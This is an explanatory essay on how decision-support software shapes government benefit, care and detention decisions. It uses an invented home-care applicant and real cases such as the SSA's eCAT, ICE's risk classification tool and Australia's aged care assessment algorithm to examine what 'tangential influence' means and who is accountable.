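# Who is accountable when software guides a government decision, and when its influence counts as tangential

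## How decision-support software enters a government decision

Public bodies decide who receives a benefit, who qualifies for a service, where a child or an older person will live and how much care the state will pay for. A decision-support tool is software that informs or structures such a decision, through its output or its design, while a person formally makes it. The tool may summarise the applicant's file, set the order of an assessor's questions, turn the answers into a score, propose a number of hours of care or rank the waiting cases. The worker is the official who handles the case and signs the result, such as a caseworker, disability examiner, nurse assessor or employment adviser.

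An automated decision is one that software makes without meaningful human involvement, as when a program compares an income figure with a limit and issues a refusal overnight. Many agencies avoid this by putting a human in the loop, which means a person must review or approve the result before it takes effect.

*Calculated Need* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) found that every US state uses automated tools in deciding who qualifies for home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Agencies hope such tools will cut costs, help share out scarce money, spare staff routine paperwork and reduce individual workers' biases, according to *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025). But the paper also reports that a faulty fraud-detection system in Michigan's unemployment insurance programme left the state with $75 million in liability.

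This raises the questions of who is accountable when the result is wrong (the worker who signed, the agency that adopted the tool or the company that built it) and how the law should classify the tool. An agency can argue that software which only informs a worker has a tangential influence on the outcome and deserves light legal treatment, though "tangential" has several possible meanings. The opposing argument is that the worker's signature proves little about how much of the outcome the software had already determined.

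### One application, from form to appeal

Marian Doyle, an invented applicant, is 79 and lives alone. A stroke left her with a weak left arm and an unsteady walk. Her daughter applies on her behalf to a public agency, also invented, for paid help at home. The comparisons come from real agencies.

The daughter fills in an online intake form. Software checks that the form is complete, matches Doyle's name against existing records and places the application in a queue. A worker opens it when its turn comes, or earlier if something in it looks urgent. Some agencies also use software to flag applications at this point. The Social Security Administration (2024), which runs the main US disability benefits, listed a model that picks out high-risk online claims for staff to review before they take further action. Nobody has yet judged Doyle's needs, but her place in the queue already affects how long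 she goes without help. In Australia about 113,150 people were waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

Software next condenses the 140 pages of records from Doyle's hospital stay into one page of diagnoses, medicines and recent falls. The worker reads that page and can open the originals. Growing medical files put pressure on agencies. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes federal money for improving several Social Security systems, including a medical-language analysis tool, because records have become more complex while staff remain few. Suppose Doyle's summary omits a physiotherapist's note that she needs someone beside her in the shower. The worker will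 learn of the note only by reading the originals or if the subject comes up during the home visit.

A nurse assessor makes that visit with a tablet. The software displays set questions and answers; the nurse asks the questions, watches Doyle move about the flat and picks a rating for each task. Australia's version, the Integrated Assessment Tool, has 13 sections and incorporates 11 validated health assessments, according to *How aged care needs assessments work*, by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. The department stresses that the assessment relies on the assessor's expert judgement. In the US, Emily Paul, one of the three researchers behind *Calculated Need*, told the health news outlet STAT (2025) that assessors rate people on what she believed were more than 250 questions. Even a long questionnaire can give a false picture. Osman and colleagues point out that people forget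 when they last fell, overestimate what they can do or feel too embarrassed to answer honestly. Doyle is proud and tells the nurse that she manages the shower by herself. The nurse, who has no note to the contrary, records her answer.

Only the software acts in the scoring step. On an invented scale, a task scores 0 points if the person does it alone, 3 if she needs supervision and 6 if she needs hands-on help, and a person qualifies for care at 18 points. Doyle scores 6 for dressing, 6 for cooking, 3 for walking, 3 for managing her medicines and 0 for bathing. Her total is 18, just enough to qualify, but it would have been 21 if the answer about the shower had been true.

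Real scales have the same general shape. Upturn's *Calculated Need* fact sheet, a short companion to the longer study, uses the example of Missouri, where an algorithm turns the ratings from a face-to-face assessment into a yes or no on eligibility. States differ in which questions they count and how heavily they weight them. Osman and colleagues found that agencies and their contractors often alter the legal criteria when they translate a regulation into scoring instructions. They add that many applicants do not know the scoring stage exists and believe that the assessment itself determines eligibility.

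The software then converts the score into suggested hours. In the invented agency, a score of 18 to 20 points gives 10 hours of help a week and a score of 21 to 26 gives 16, so Doyle's answer about the shower has reduced her weekly help by six hours. How binding the number is varies from place to place. According to the Colorado Department of Health Care Policy and Financing's *Nurse Assessor and Skilled Care Acuity Assessment Implementation* (2025), a nurse's assessment in Colorado leads to a letter of recommended services and hours, which the home health agency consults before it asks for authorisation. In Washington State, the rule on the State Legislature's website makes the calculated figure the maximum number of hours available for a care plan, and officials work out how to use hours within it.

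A worker must then sign. In Doyle's agency, the worker sees the nurse's ratings, the score and the 10-hour figure, and may override the tool's calculation by writing down a reason. Ten hours looks low for a woman who lives alone after a stroke, but nothing on the screen contradicts that figure, and the worker approves it.

The worker's choice can be much narrower, as it is in Australia. A second official there, the assessment delegate, reviews the assessor's recommendations, decides whether to approve them and records the reasons. The department's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) requires delegates to look at the entire client record first. They can disagree with a recommendation or send the file back, but they can send it back only once for a review of the assessment answers. They cannot raise or lower a person's ongoing classification under Support at Home, the national home-care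 programme. According to Liao, writing for the Aged Care Guide website, early guidance had promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before launch.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, examined this arrangement and judged the department's administration of it unreasonable, as EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported in October. The Ombudsman wants a law that lets delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate. In November a Senate committee also called for legislation to allow overrides, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that standard scoring shares it out consistently and fairly. That is a serious argument, and the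 Ombudsman did not test whether the classifications were clinically right or count how often they were wrong. But the person who signs these decisions has no power to change the funding level. In that respect the system comes close to automated decision-making, even though the assessor's judgement shapes the answers that go in.

After the signature, software fills in a standard letter and the agency sends it. This notice gives Doyle the result (10 hours a week) and the deadline for an appeal. Depending on the agency, it may also include the score or the zero for bathing. In Australia, the Ombudsman complained that public information did not adequately explain how answers become results.

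Doyle's daughter appeals. A hearing officer looks at the case afresh, and the tool's output becomes evidence that either side can dispute. The daughter needs the scoring rules to show that one answer took away six hours, but such material can be hard to get. In an Idaho lawsuit that Osman and colleagues describe, the organisation that owned an assessment argued that its manual was proprietary and that the plaintiffs could not have it.

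Timing also matters because someone who already receives care may keep it during an appeal, while a first-time applicant such as Doyle has no earlier hours to keep. In a 2024 case before the Rhode Island Executive Office of Health and Human Services, a daughter challenged a cut to a parent's home care that followed a new assessment, and the parent kept the existing 50 hours a week while the appeal was pending.

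### Fixed rules, learned patterns and language models

Doyle's case involves more than one kind of software. Her score comes from rules-based software, which applies instructions that people wrote in advance, so the same answers always produce the same score. Australia's aged care tool is a current example. The Australian National Audit Office describes it as a "rules-based algorithm" that sorts older people into funding levels (there are eight for ongoing home support). The trade outlet HelloCare (2025) reported that the department insists the tool is not artificial intelligence.

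In machine learning, developers give a program many past cases, and the program extracts statistical patterns that it then applies to new ones. Nobody writes the resulting rule by hand, and it may be hard to state in words. The Social Security Administration's 2024 inventory included such models, which look for the disability decisions most likely to contain errors and refer them for a quality check. The models affect which decisions are reviewed but do not award or refuse benefits. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban noted in 2025 that benefits agencies also use machine learning to detect unusual transactions.

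Doyle's file summary could come from a large language model, a machine-learning system that learns from very large amounts of text and produces text. Social workers in England and Scotland already use such models to transcribe and summarise conversations and to draft case notes and statutory assessments, the formal records of need that the law requires. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports on a study of these tools across 17 local authorities, which drew on 39 interviews with frontline social workers and senior managers. Parker (2026), writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute in *Scribe and prejudice*, sees a real benefit in that social workers could spend considerably more time with the people in their care. But a model could also write a fluent sentence that misreports what someone told the social worker. The researchers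 warned that inaccurate records could affect later decisions about a person, and BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* adds, from the same research, that the social worker could face professional or legal repercussions for the error. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) instead places responsibility on the public institutions that design and implement such systems. Both positions can be right, since a professional may have a duty to check a record while the institution has a duty to supply a tool that the professional can realistically check.

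A tool's sophistication is a poor guide to how much it affects the outcome. A points table from the 1990s could fix a person's hours to the minute, while a modern language model might only tidy the spelling in a case note. For this reason, the National Health Law Program's *Principles for Fairer, More Responsive Automated Decision-Making Systems* covers simple protocols as well as machine learning. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban agree, arguing that fixed rules and learned models share several risks: mistakes in turning policy into code, poor input data, and the loss of anyone's ability to judge unusual circumstances. They acknowledge the opposing view that software for applying eligibility rules has its own uses and problems and needs separate treatment. The choice matters because a law that covers only "AI" in the narrow sense may not reach the scoring table that cut Doyle's hours by six.

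### What a risk class triggers

A decision is rights-impacting, in the ordinary sense, when it grants, cuts or refuses something to which a person has a legal right, or when it affects liberty, family or health. (US federal policy also used the phrase as a formal category until April 2025, when "high-impact AI" replaced it.) The definition needs both parts because a test of legal entitlement alone would miss much of American home care. Anyone who qualifies for Medicaid has a right to care in an institution, but states need not offer most forms of home care, and a person the state has found eligible can still spend years on a waiting list, as Osman and colleagues explain. Doyle's case meets the definition with or without a legal right to the care, because help with washing, eating and medicines affects health.

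The class that a law or policy assigns to a tool determines what the agency must do before and after starting to use it. A high class generally brings some mix of the same duties, though the details differ between regimes, and a tool in a low class may be exempt from most of them. These duties include testing the tool on realistic cases, testing it again after major changes, and writing an impact assessment, which sets out whom the tool could harm and how the agency will prevent that harm. They also include telling people that software played a part in their case, giving them a route to a human who can reconsider the result, and disclosing the tool publicly. The Social Security Administration, for instance, posts a compliance plan and a downloadable inventory of its current and planned uses.

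The Australian dispute shows some of what these duties involve. Asked about testing, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the assessment questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 completed assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result. Testing and disclosure take staff, money and months, so an agency has a reason to prefer the low class even for a tool it sincerely believes is harmless.

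## What "tangential influence" can mean

"Tangential" is an everyday word for an influence too slight or too indirect to matter, and it has no settled legal meaning. Lawmakers have used similar terms. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose main duties begin in January 2027, regulates how businesses in the state use software that materially influences important decisions about people, including decisions on public benefits. It exempts "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" but doesn't define those three terms, which differ in ordinary usage. A trivial use makes little difference to the result. A clerical use is a kind of task, such as copying a date from a form, and it matters a great deal if the date is wrong. An incidental use is a by-product of some other activity.

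An agency that calls its tool's role tangential could likewise mean any of four things:

- The worker would have reached the same decision without the tool's output (a causal claim).
- The reasons for the decision stand without the output (a justificatory claim).
- The tool handles only clerical steps (a procedural claim).
- The tool acts early in the process or far from the final decision (a positional claim).

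The agency may be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

### The four senses

The causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened without the output. This is hard to check because a worker can't decide the same case both with and without having seen the output. The comparison also needs a stated alternative. If Marian Doyle's agency switched off its summariser, the worker might read all 140 pages of her hospital records, or might skim the first ten to get to other files. The summary could be worse than careful reading but better than skimming.

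Researchers address the first difficulty by comparing groups. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which workers could see an algorithm's output for one group of children but not for a control group. Children in the first group had 21 percent fewer hospital stays for injuries. The tool only informed the workers, but its influence was large and apparently good. Influence can also vary from case to case. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of child welfare caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range risk scores.

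An agency's reason for buying a tool is also relevant to whether the tool influences outcomes. Software that saves typing can work without changing any outcome, but software meant to make decisions more consistent or less biased fails unless it changes some. An agency that advertises more consistent or less biased decisions therefore can't plausibly claim that the tool makes no difference.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) contains the clearest official version of the justificatory claim. The memo, by the director of the US Office of Personnel Management, advises federal agencies on which hiring tools need extra safeguards. Under the memo, agencies should identify what actually supplies the justification for a decision. If software summarises an applicant's documents and an official then reads the documents and bases the decision on them, the official's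 review supplies the justification. If the official approves the output without that review, or merely restates the software's rationale in the file, the software supplies the justification.

A good practical argument for looking at reasons is that an appeal body can read them, whereas nobody can observe what a worker would have decided without the tool. But people are good at finding reasons for a conclusion they reached some other way. Kupor partly guards against this by adding, for the screening of applicants, that the official would have to reach the same result from the source documents themselves. That is a causal condition, and it is difficult to verify once the official has seen the output.

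A procedural claim is easier to check before anyone uses the tool, because it depends only on the type of task. Australian federal agencies describe their AI using a classification in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix D*. It lists document summaries under workplace productivity, correspondence triage under workflow automation, and case triage and benefit assessment support under decision-making. Agencies can choose several categories for one tool, so software that summarises medical files for a benefits assessor could belong under both productivity and decision-making.

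Governments disagree about where clerical work ends. Colorado's statute excludes a tool used solely to summarise, organise or route information for human review. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers a summary of a client's information if officers use it to determine eligibility, but not a check that every mandatory field on a form is filled in. The Canadian line suits files like Doyle's better, because reducing 140 pages to one means choosing what the worker will not see, while checking for empty fields does not.

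The positional claim relies on the software's distance from the final decision. According to *When is a decision automated?*, the UK Home Office used software between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. The software acted before an official had considered the merits of an application, and the risk level affected how closely the official scrutinised it.

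Some regulators count a tool even if it is used well before the final decision. In OVIC's *Public transparency when using AI and automated systems* (2025), the information commissioner for the Australian state of Victoria counts a tool used in an earlier step if the organisation relies on that step in making the final decision. The Canadian guide covers support at any point in the process. Under Australian federal privacy law, organisations must disclose certain programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision from 10 December 2026, as the federal information commissioner explains in OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). This law is less definite, because the word "directly" leaves some room to argue that a tool used early in the process isn't covered.

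Sometimes a tool has limited influence because it is far removed from the decision. New York City's child welfare agency uses a model to choose about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year for an extra quality review. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), neither the investigators nor the reviewers see the scores. Reviewers can guess that a case they receive scored high, and the model still determines which investigations get a second look. Even so, hiding the scores gives some support to the city's statement that the tool does not inform decisions about services for a family.

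### Four cases that pull the senses apart

The table sets four invented cases against the four senses. "Yes" means that the tool's influence counts as tangential in that sense.

| Case | Causal | Justificatory | Procedural | Positional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summary omits one medical letter | No | Yes, on paper | Yes | Yes |
| A score matches the worker's own view | Yes, in this case | Yes, if the worker's notes support the result | No | No |
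| A queue sorter delays an urgent file | Yes, for the content of the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A suggestion tips a borderline file | No | Yes | No | No |

Doyle's file is an example of the omitted letter, since she lost six hours of help a week because her summary left out a note. The summariser did a clerical job at an early stage. The worker cited the nurse's ratings in the reasons and never mentioned the summary. An appeal officer who compared those reasons with the one-page summary would find nothing wrong, because the note is missing from both. Under Kupor's requirement that an official review the underlying record, the official would catch the error if they actually read the 140 pages.

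The matching score has the opposite pattern. An experienced worker reads another applicant's file and writes down 16 hours. She then opens the tool, which also shows 16. The score is central to the process but has changed nothing. If it had shown 10, though, she might have changed her figure. To classify a tool, an agency needs to know what workers do when their figure differs from the tool's, and it cannot learn that from cases where the two match.

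In the third case, a man with a fast-progressing muscle disease applies for help at home. Sorting software finds no recent hospital stay on his form and places him behind 900 other people. A worker reaches his file nine weeks later and awards the same hours of help he would have received in the first week. By then he has fallen on the stairs and broken a hip. The software routed his application early in the process and left no trace in the reasons or the result. Its influence can pass as tangential in all four senses, but the delay it caused did him serious harm.

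A causal test covers this harm only if it counts delay as part of the outcome. Australia's classification helps a little, since its decision-making category includes a failure to act. Canada's guide covers triage by complexity where the software has set the criteria, but not triage by fixed legal rules such as age or province. Colorado's statute exempts administrative routing and other routine processes, but only if they do not materially influence access to a service. A lawyer for the man with the broken hip could argue that a nine-week delay materially influences access.

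In a borderline case, a tool can change the outcome without anyone making an error. An applicant's records would support either 10 or 16 hours a week, and the rules leave the choice to the worker, who leans towards 16. The tool suggests 10. She rereads the file with that figure in mind, finds good grounds for it and writes them down. An appeal officer would probably uphold the decision, but without the tool the applicant would have had six more hours a week.

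A defender of the justificatory sense can reply that the applicant had a right to a lawful, well-reasoned decision and got one. Another worker might have chosen 10 hours without the software. That seems a fair answer to one applicant. It is less convincing if the tool shifts every borderline decision in the same direction, because the agency has then changed its policy in practice without anyone deciding to.

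### One case and forty thousand

Doyle's invented scale shows how a small change in the average score can hide larger effects on some applicants. Applicants get no care below 18 points, 10 hours a week at 18, and 16 hours at 21. Suppose the agency assesses 40,000 people a year, and for one applicant in ten its software leads assessors to rate one task a step too low, which lowers that person's score by 3 points. The average score falls by 0.3 points, which sounds negligible.

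That is 4,000 people whose scores are too low. Most of them stay in the same band, so their hours of care don't change. But suppose 15 percent of them should have scored exactly 18 and another 20 percent exactly 21. Then 600 people fall to 15 points and get no care, while 800 fall from 21 to 18 and get six hours a week less. Together they lose 10,800 hours of help every week (600 × 10 plus 800 × 6). The agency could truthfully report that 96.5 percent of its decisions would have been the same without the tool, and that the average loss was about 16 minutes a week per applicant.

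It also matters who the 1,400 are. If the software tends to miss physiotherapy notes, they will mostly be people recovering from strokes and falls. A small number of changes by a human overseer can matter too. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) used a standard machine-learning dataset and let an overseer depart from the algorithm's recommendations only a limited number of times. Those departures could still have a significant effect on the overall results. A low rate of changed decisions is therefore weak evidence of a small effect, whether the software or the person checking it causes the changes.

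An average can stay the same while individual outcomes change. In *Better Together?*, injuries fell with the overall rate of investigation held constant, so an auditor who looked only at that rate would have seen no influence.

This kind of influence is nearly impossible to prove from a single file. Doyle's daughter can at least point to a missing note, but another of the 1,400 may have no evidence at all, since the assessor can honestly call the rating a close judgement. The pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions, and the agency usually holds the data.

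### Influence and stakes

How far a tool influences a decision is separate from how much the decision matters, so a tool with little influence can do far more harm to the people it affects than one with complete influence. A program that assigns appointment times at a licensing office has complete influence over something minor. If it makes each of 40,000 visitors wait ten minutes longer than necessary, it wastes about 6,700 hours in total, but nobody suffers much. A summariser that changes only one home-care decision in a thousand affects 40 people over 40,000 cases. If each loses six hours of care a week for a year, each goes without 312 hours of help with washing, dressing and meals.

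Several official tests separate how much an output influences a decision from how much is at stake. Kupor tells agencies to ask whether the output is a principal basis for a decision and, separately, whether the decision has a significant effect on someone's interests. A UK Government policy paper addresses the stakes by asking whether a process affects a person's rights or eligibility for a programme. Everyday phrases tend to combine the two questions. For example, the Australian government designed its AI policy to exclude "incidental and lower risk uses of AI", according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Basic information*. But a use can be incidental without being low-risk, as in the case of the missing shower note.

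The US Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory shows how the confusion arises. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, written in early 2025 under the older "rights-impacting" category, examined tools that the department had placed outside that category. One was a translation tool that helps immigration staff speak with people who know little English. The department seems to have reasoned partly that staff would not use it alone for materials vital to someone's rights or benefits. The article argues that officers will probably use it to convey deadlines, and that a person who misses a deadline may lose a right. Even a tool that is nearly always accurate could do grave harm if it gets one date wrong.

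But the article goes too far in the other direction when it concludes that nearly everything about these operations is rights-impacting. On that view, the importance of a decision determines how every tool used around it is classified, so a spell-checker in an asylum office would need the same safeguards as a score that predicts who will abscond. High stakes are a good reason to check an agency's claim of slight influence more carefully, but they do not show that the claim is false.

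### In which sense, and shown how?

A claim that a tool's role is tangential needs to specify in which sense, and the agency needs to support it with evidence. Agencies often cite the worker's freedom to disagree. New York City labels a tool "Informative" if employees use or disregard its output at will. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation gives the example of a score for a resident's needs that a case manager sees while determining eligibility for a programme. The label shows that case managers may disregard the score, but not how often they do, or whether they look at anything else when they are busy.

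The right evidence depends on the claim. For a causal claim, the agency can compare decisions that workers made with and without the output. For a justificatory claim, it can sample files and check whether the recorded reasons rest on source documents that the worker opened. For a procedural claim, it can check what the tool leaves out or rearranges. For a positional claim, it can examine what happens to the people whom the tool places at the back of the queue. If Doyle's agency tells her daughter that the summariser is only a clerical aid, the daughter can ask how often its summaries omit a document that would have changed a rating. The agency could find out by having staff read a few hundred complete files.

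## How a tool shapes a decision it does not make

Marian Doyle lost six hours of care a week because her summary left out one note. Software can also influence a worker who has read every page. Its designers choose which questions come first, which results it can recommend, whether the worker may change a result and how much effort a change takes. Agencies usually have respectable reasons for these choices. They want to reach similar results in similar cases across every office, clear backlogs and make sure new staff cover every step the law requires.

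### The order of the questions

Disability examiners in US state offices use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which the Social Security Administration began rolling out nationally in 2009. They answer its questions screen by screen as they work through a claim. eCAT does not produce a score or recommend a result, but it uses their entries to assemble the Disability Determination Explanation, the document that sets out why the agency approved or refused the claim.

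The screens follow five legal steps. First, earning more than a set amount from work normally ends the claim. Second, the claim fails if the claimant has no severe medical impairment. Third, the claimant qualifies if the impairment matches or equals one on an official list. Otherwise, the examiner asks whether the claimant can still do a past job and, if not, any other work that exists in the national economy. The claim fails if the answer to either question is yes.

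Each entry an examiner makes in eCAT determines what the examiner sees next, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011). If the examiner enters that the claimant is working, eCAT shows a series of questions about that work; if not, it opens a different path. An early mistake can therefore lead to the wrong questions, although one user told the inspectors that only human error, not eCAT, caused incorrect decisions.

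The agency had a practical need for such guidance. In September 2010, 17.6 percent of the state examiners were trainees, and staff told the inspectors that eCAT made it difficult to miss a step. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) gives this some support. The inspectors examined 500 decisions from 2010, of which examiners had made 366 with eCAT and 134 without it. They looked for four issues that agency policy requires examiners to address, such as the credibility of the claimant's account of symptoms. They found 11 omissions, all in the files without eCAT. (They checked only whether the examiner had addressed an issue, not whether the examiner had got it right.)

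The effect on speed was mixed. First decisions took 81 days on average with eCAT and 72 without. But in a separate sample of appealed cases, hearing offices took 297 days when eCAT had been used for the first decision and 400 when it had not.

More surprisingly, examiners approved 39.1 percent of claims with eCAT and 50.0 percent without it. Nobody assigned cases to eCAT at random, and the inspectors did not establish how experienced the examiners were, so the tool may not have caused the gap. The samples were also small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 21 percentage points.

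The inspectors thought more consistent application of policy was a likely benefit, since the lower rate was closer to the national average of 35.7 percent. But the average doesn't establish which claims deserved approval. The prompts might have helped examiners notice proper grounds for refusal, or they might have made a justified approval harder to document. An agency that calls such a tool purely organisational would need to find out which of these happened.

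### Software as an unpublished rule

Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer, argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (2026) that eCAT narrows legal reasoning as well as organising it. The law often allows an official to reason through a case by more than one route. If the software has no screen for one of those routes, the examiner is unlikely to take it, and the explanation will not mention it. A court that later reviews the file sees what looks like a complete chain of reasons, so it has no cause to ask why one argument is absent. The claimant can't challenge a justification that nobody asked the examiner to give.

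US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt a rule with binding effect. Courts look at whether a measure binds officials in practice, whatever form it takes, but the law exempts rules about an agency's own organisation and procedure. Talbert proposes treating software as a possible binding rule when three conditions hold together:

- Officials must use it in decisions that affect benefits, liberty or other legally protected interests.
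- Its design limits the legally permissible lines of reasoning across cases.
- That structure becomes part of the official record that courts review.

Small changes to the interface would not qualify. When the conditions are met, Talbert wants the agency to disclose the features that steer decisions, such as the order of the steps and the entries that open or close each path, but does not ask for the source code. Talbert also wants the agency to consider whether a substantial change to those features needs public consultation.

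An agency could reply that eCAT merely organises an individual judgment, since the examiner still weighs the evidence and the five steps come from a published regulation. Talbert answers that the software's constraints are different in kind, because they exist before anyone opens the file, apply to every case and cannot be adjusted by the examiner. But a paper checklist can have the same features, and nobody expects a public consultation on a checklist that repeats the regulation. Talbert's argument therefore depends on showing that the software excludes reasoning the law allows.

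Talbert's main example is Administrative Message 14056, a staff notice with a 2014 number that accompanied version 9.0 of eCAT. The Social Security Administration changed the software, without amending the regulation, so that examiners could no longer "inadvertently" use vocational rule 204.00 to direct a decision. Under agency policy, a vocational rule can either direct the result or serve as a framework for the examiner's judgment, and the agency's *Medical-Vocational Guidelines* include a section on using Rule 204.00 as a framework. If that was already the rule's only proper use, the new version prevented a mistake and suppressed no lawful argument. The word "inadvertently" also suggests this. The example shows that the agency can block a line of reasoning for every examiner at once by changing the software, but not that it has blocked a lawful one.

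Examiners can also record an argument that none of the standard questions prompts. The Social Security Administration's *Documenting the Rationale in Adult Initial Claims* (2026) provides a section of the explanation where they discuss their analysis, explain how they used judgment to resolve an issue, and address evidence that belongs nowhere else. Having this section does not guarantee that an examiner with a heavy caseload will write such an argument.

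Talbert's description of eCAT as mandatory also needs some qualification. In the inspectors' sample from the rollout period, examiners decided 27 percent of claims without it. Since then the agency has been moving work to a newer program, the Disability Case Processing System. The Social Security Administration's *General* (2025), a revision of staff instructions on medical evaluation, removed references to "eCAT or legacy systems", although the agency's *Explaining Title XVI Childhood Disability Evaluation Determinations* still names eCAT as one place to record a child's case. The argument also applies to the newer program, because examiners who use it still produce the same kind of explanation.

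A claimant normally has to ask for reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then a review by the agency's Appeals Council before a court can review the examiner's explanation. Each stage is a chance to raise an argument that the first examiner left out, but only for people who appeal the refusal.

The inspectors also found that in offices that had missed the official training, most examiners decided the claim first and filled in eCAT afterwards. This left them free to reason as they liked, but their explanations did not always give the whole rationale, so a reader of the file could not always follow their reasoning. Where staff used eCAT as intended, the documents seem to have been reasonably good. Of the 52 judges and attorney advisers who answered the inspectors' questions, 36 found them sufficient.

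Talbert requires that the structure enter the official record. Doyle's summariser did what Talbert fears when it removed a fact before the assessment began, but it would probably fail this test because it left no trace in the reasons. A narrow test is easier for courts to apply, but this one leaves out some of the tools whose influence is hardest to see.

### Taking away a recommendation

The US immigration detention system offers firmer evidence that changing software can work like changing policy. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security adopted the Risk Classification Assessment for people in the custody of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), as *Punishing with Impunity* recounts (Koulish and Evans, 2022). The department wanted to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might flee or be dangerous. The software assessed those risks from a person's history and originally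 had four possible outputs, including detention without bond, detention with the possibility of bond and outright release (The Intercept, 2020). An ICE officer then made the decision, and a supervisor could overrule it.

On 5 June 2017 ICE changed the software so that it could no longer recommend release. It could still recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, but the same update cut referrals by two-thirds. From then on the software recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, though officers kept the power to release people.

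Talbert mentions an estimate that this change cut releases by half. The estimate comes from Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025), which uses regression discontinuity in time. This method compares decisions just before a sudden change with those just after it, allowing for any trend already under way. People whom ICE detained in the first days of June 2017 should closely resemble those it detained a week later, so if the release rate changes abruptly on the date of the update, the update is the most likely cause. Hausman found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent, so about five more people in every hundred stayed in detention.

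Officers rejected the software's advice only slightly more often after it stopped recommending release for anyone, and supervisors offset part of that increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release. If officers had been treating the software as one opinion among several, their rejections should have risen much more.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking, is too simple an explanation for this, because officers were selective and leaned towards detention. Before the update, they had rejected well over half of the software's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. Hausman suggests that their lack of independence may explain the pattern, since ICE officers answer to supervisors in a way that judges setting bail do not. An officer in that position may read a recommendation to detain as an instruction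 from management.

The update also changed the software's flight-risk scores, and Hausman could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of removing the release recommendation. The halving can therefore be attributed only to the update as a whole. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, which draws on cases from 2013 to 2019, presents evidence that officers began to depart from the tool's advice in February 2017, soon after President Trump's inauguration. On that account, the June update formalised a no-release policy that officers had already begun to apply. The two findings are compatible, because practice can change gradually for four months and then abruptly on the day the software changes, but the software does not explain the entire decline.

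A more dramatic figure from New York calls for caution for the same reason. Slate's *How Automation Bias Encourages the Use of Flawed Algorithms* reports that ICE's New York office favoured release for about 47 percent of low-risk detainees between 2013 and June 2017, but for only 3 percent from then until September 2019. The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained the data. Because the periods are so long, the comparison captures every change in enforcement, including the software.

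Talbert considers ICE a stronger example than eCAT because the agency eliminated an outcome. Strictly, ICE eliminated only the recommendation to release. Officers kept formal discretion and still chose release in about one decision in twenty, but the release rate halved.

### Taking away the override

In Australian home care, the worker has even less discretion over the main result. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined the funding class for ongoing help under Support at Home. An assessment can take up to three hours for a person with complex needs. The assessor records answers and completes relevant clinical tests, such as those for memory, mobility, continence and depression, some of which apply only if earlier answers meet certain criteria. One algorithm turns the entries into a funding class and another assigns a priority category, according to EconoTimes.

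The link between answers and funding rests on human judgment. According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts estimated from the assessment answers how much support a person would need. The article objects that experts disagree, that each clinical test has its own error rate, and that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests. The errors do compound when they all lean the same way, as when a proud applicant plays down every difficulty, but they partly cancel when one test overstates a person's needs and another understates them. The article's more serious objection is that no studies show how well the integrated assessments predict the services people go on to need.

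The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing limited when assessors and the delegates who sign the decisions could override the tool. Its guidance for November 2025, released under freedom of information law in *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), allowed them to override it to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or to recommend residential care for someone who was not also getting ongoing home support. They could not use the override to move a person from, say, class 3 to class 4, so an assessor could not correct the result for a woman with dementia whom the tool had placed one class too low.

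According to an internal note from October 2025, the delegate makes the classification decision, but the Aged Care Act requires the delegate to follow the methods in the rules. *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that a department official, asked in Parliament what delegates were for if they couldn't change the result, described their role as a check. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" because assessors document their advice first, as Egan (2026) reported in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*. Assessors do document their advice first, but they have no remedy when their accurate answers produce an unsuitable classification.

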